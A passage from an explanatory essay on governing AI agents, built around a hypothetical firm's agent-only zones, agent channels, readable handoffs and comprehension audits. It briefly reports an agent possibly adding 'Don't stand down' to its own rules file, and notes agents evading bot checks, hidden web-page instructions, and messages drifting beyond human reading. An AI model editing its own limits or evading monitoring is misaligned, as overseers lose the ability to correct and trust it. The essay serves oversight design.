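| Use master credentials | They can create or widen any other credential | Staff store them where no agent's account or computer can reach |
| Delete backups | Deletion removes the remedy for other mistakes | Another hosting account holds them and delays every deletion by a week |
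| Change the zone's rules | An agent that can do this can give itself the other three powers | The rules sit outside the zone, and two engineers must agree to a change |

Requiring two engineers applies separation of duty to the most powerful action of the four. Apart from releases, these actions are rare, so the requests should cause little approval fatigue. But the rule causes delays when something breaks at night and the only engineer awake needs a second signature.

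The Matplotlib dispute shows why the rules should be kept outside the zone. MJ Rathbun's character and limits were in a text file, which was described there as the agent's own "to evolve". The operator said they didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added, and the agent may have written it. Either way, the file no longer reliably recorded what the operator had wanted.

Official guidance supports this approach in general terms. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, such as those that run power plants. The principles call for human oversight and leave people responsible for safety. The 2026 advice from six national cyber agencies is to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and keep them away from master credentials and backups. For AI research, *Comprehension Audits to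 Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that people must explicitly approve, and take part in, any step by which an AI system replicates or improves itself.

The EU AI Act requires oversight, which is different from excluding AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limits, and can step in or stop them. The AI still does the work, whereas Zig's policy requires people to do it. A company could satisfy Article 14 with agents in all its systems, and banning agents from one system wouldn't by itself satisfy it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the act doesn't specify well how much the overseers must understand.

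The original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, so a company has to check the current date for its kind of system. Tidewell's repair agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, which cover uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. If so, Tidewell's human-approval rules would be voluntary.

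### Channels built for agents

Rules can also reserve a space for agents. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", in which an online service handles agents' traffic separately from everyone else's. Hospitals and payment companies already separate sensitive traffic this way, and home routers offer guest networks for unfamiliar devices. A channel might be a software interface designed for agents or a block of internet addresses reserved for them.

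Suppose patients start asking their own AI agents to book dental appointments through Tidewell. With a separate channel for agents, Tidewell could measure how much of its traffic came from them and let them cancel a mistaken booking automatically. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, Tidewell could close the channel while people kept booking through the website. Agents would also avoid web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions in details people don't notice, although instructions planted in an ordinary message could still reach them.

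Telling which traffic belongs in the channel is difficult. An agent can write a short script that makes the booking, and to Tidewell the script looks like any other program. The puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines are unreliable. A service could flag anything that clicks faster than a person can, but that would also catch ordinary software, and an agent could evade the check by slowing down.

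Chan and colleagues worry little about ordinary software using the agent channel, because the channel's rules would apply to it too. Agents that stay outside are a bigger problem, since monitoring would miss them and closing the channel wouldn't stop them. Chan and colleagues propose attracting agents with faster service and higher limits, but warned in 2025 that this might work only while agents struggled with websites designed for people. A year later, MJ Rathbun worked through an ordinary GitHub account, so convenience alone may no longer be enough. The problem is smaller inside a company, because Tidewell can make the channel its own agents' only route.

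A channel could also require each agent to carry an identifier linked to the person or company responsible for it, which Chan and colleagues compare to a license plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only after the agent causes harm. This would have helped Shambaugh find the operator. But the system would also create a store of personal data that someone could steal or misuse, and it would work only on services that require the identifier.

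How much of this a company can arrange by itself depends on who controls the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. Tidewell is in the first, because it alone governs its repair agents. It would be in the second if clinics' agents also used its systems, and it would then have to agree on shared rules with the clinics. It would be in the third if patients' agents arrived over the open internet, where no central authority would govern both sides.

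Reid and colleagues warn that messages between agents can drift into forms that people can't read, and that oversight can become overloaded before anyone intervenes. Tidewell could therefore refuse any handoff between zones if an engineer couldn't follow it. For the late reminders, the repair agent would have to state in plain language what it found, which records it read, what it changed and which action it requests next. Software would attach the test results and the access log, because a readable account can still be false. A short, fixed format would also make hiding signals in the message harder, though not impossible.

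### Understanding work that people no longer do

A serious objection to agent-only zones is that people who never enter them lose their skill at the work done there and their understanding of it. If Tidewell's engineers only read handoffs for two years, they may approve releases they can't judge and may be unable to repair the reminder system when the agents fail.

Bodkin and colleagues collect evidence for this worry. In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who used AI while learning a new code library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they didn't save significant time. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can supervise and approve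 work without understanding it, and they consider such approval meaningless.

However, this evidence comes from people working closely with AI, so it isn't specifically an argument against separation. Engineers who share a workspace with an agent can read what it writes, but many don't. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, says he barely looks at raw code anymore. A checked interface could even help if it required agents to explain their work and somebody to read the explanation.

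Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work with "comprehension audits", which resemble the oral defense of a thesis:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of finished work, which may include hundreds of code changes.
2. The people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. Between them, they need a thorough grasp of the design, how the code behaves and how they produced it. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.
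3. If they fail, development of that work stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they have closed the gap.
4. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

Auditing a few changes can reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If Tidewell's engineers couldn't explain one change in five, an audit of ten randomly chosen changes would have an 89% chance of including at least one they couldn't explain. But such an audit is a poor way to find a rare but disastrous change. If one change in 1,000 contained code that stole patient records, an audit of ten would have a 1% chance of including it.

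The audits may also change behavior between tests. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, and they expect audits to have the same effect. However, they found no AI company that has published a rule making continued development depend on staff showing they understand the work.

Explaining a repair and making one are different skills, so an engineer might pass every audit and still be slow to find a fault alone. Tidewell could reserve some bugs, including a few difficult ones, for engineers to fix without agents, much as Matplotlib protects some problems for beginners. It would have to accept that clinics would wait longer for those repairs.

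Nobody seems to have tested whether readable handoffs, audits and reserved practice preserve employees' skills when a company keeps its agents in a separate zone. A useful trial would assign some teams to share a workspace with agents and others to work through a checked interface, with and without audits. After six months, every team would repair an unfamiliar fault with the agents switched off.
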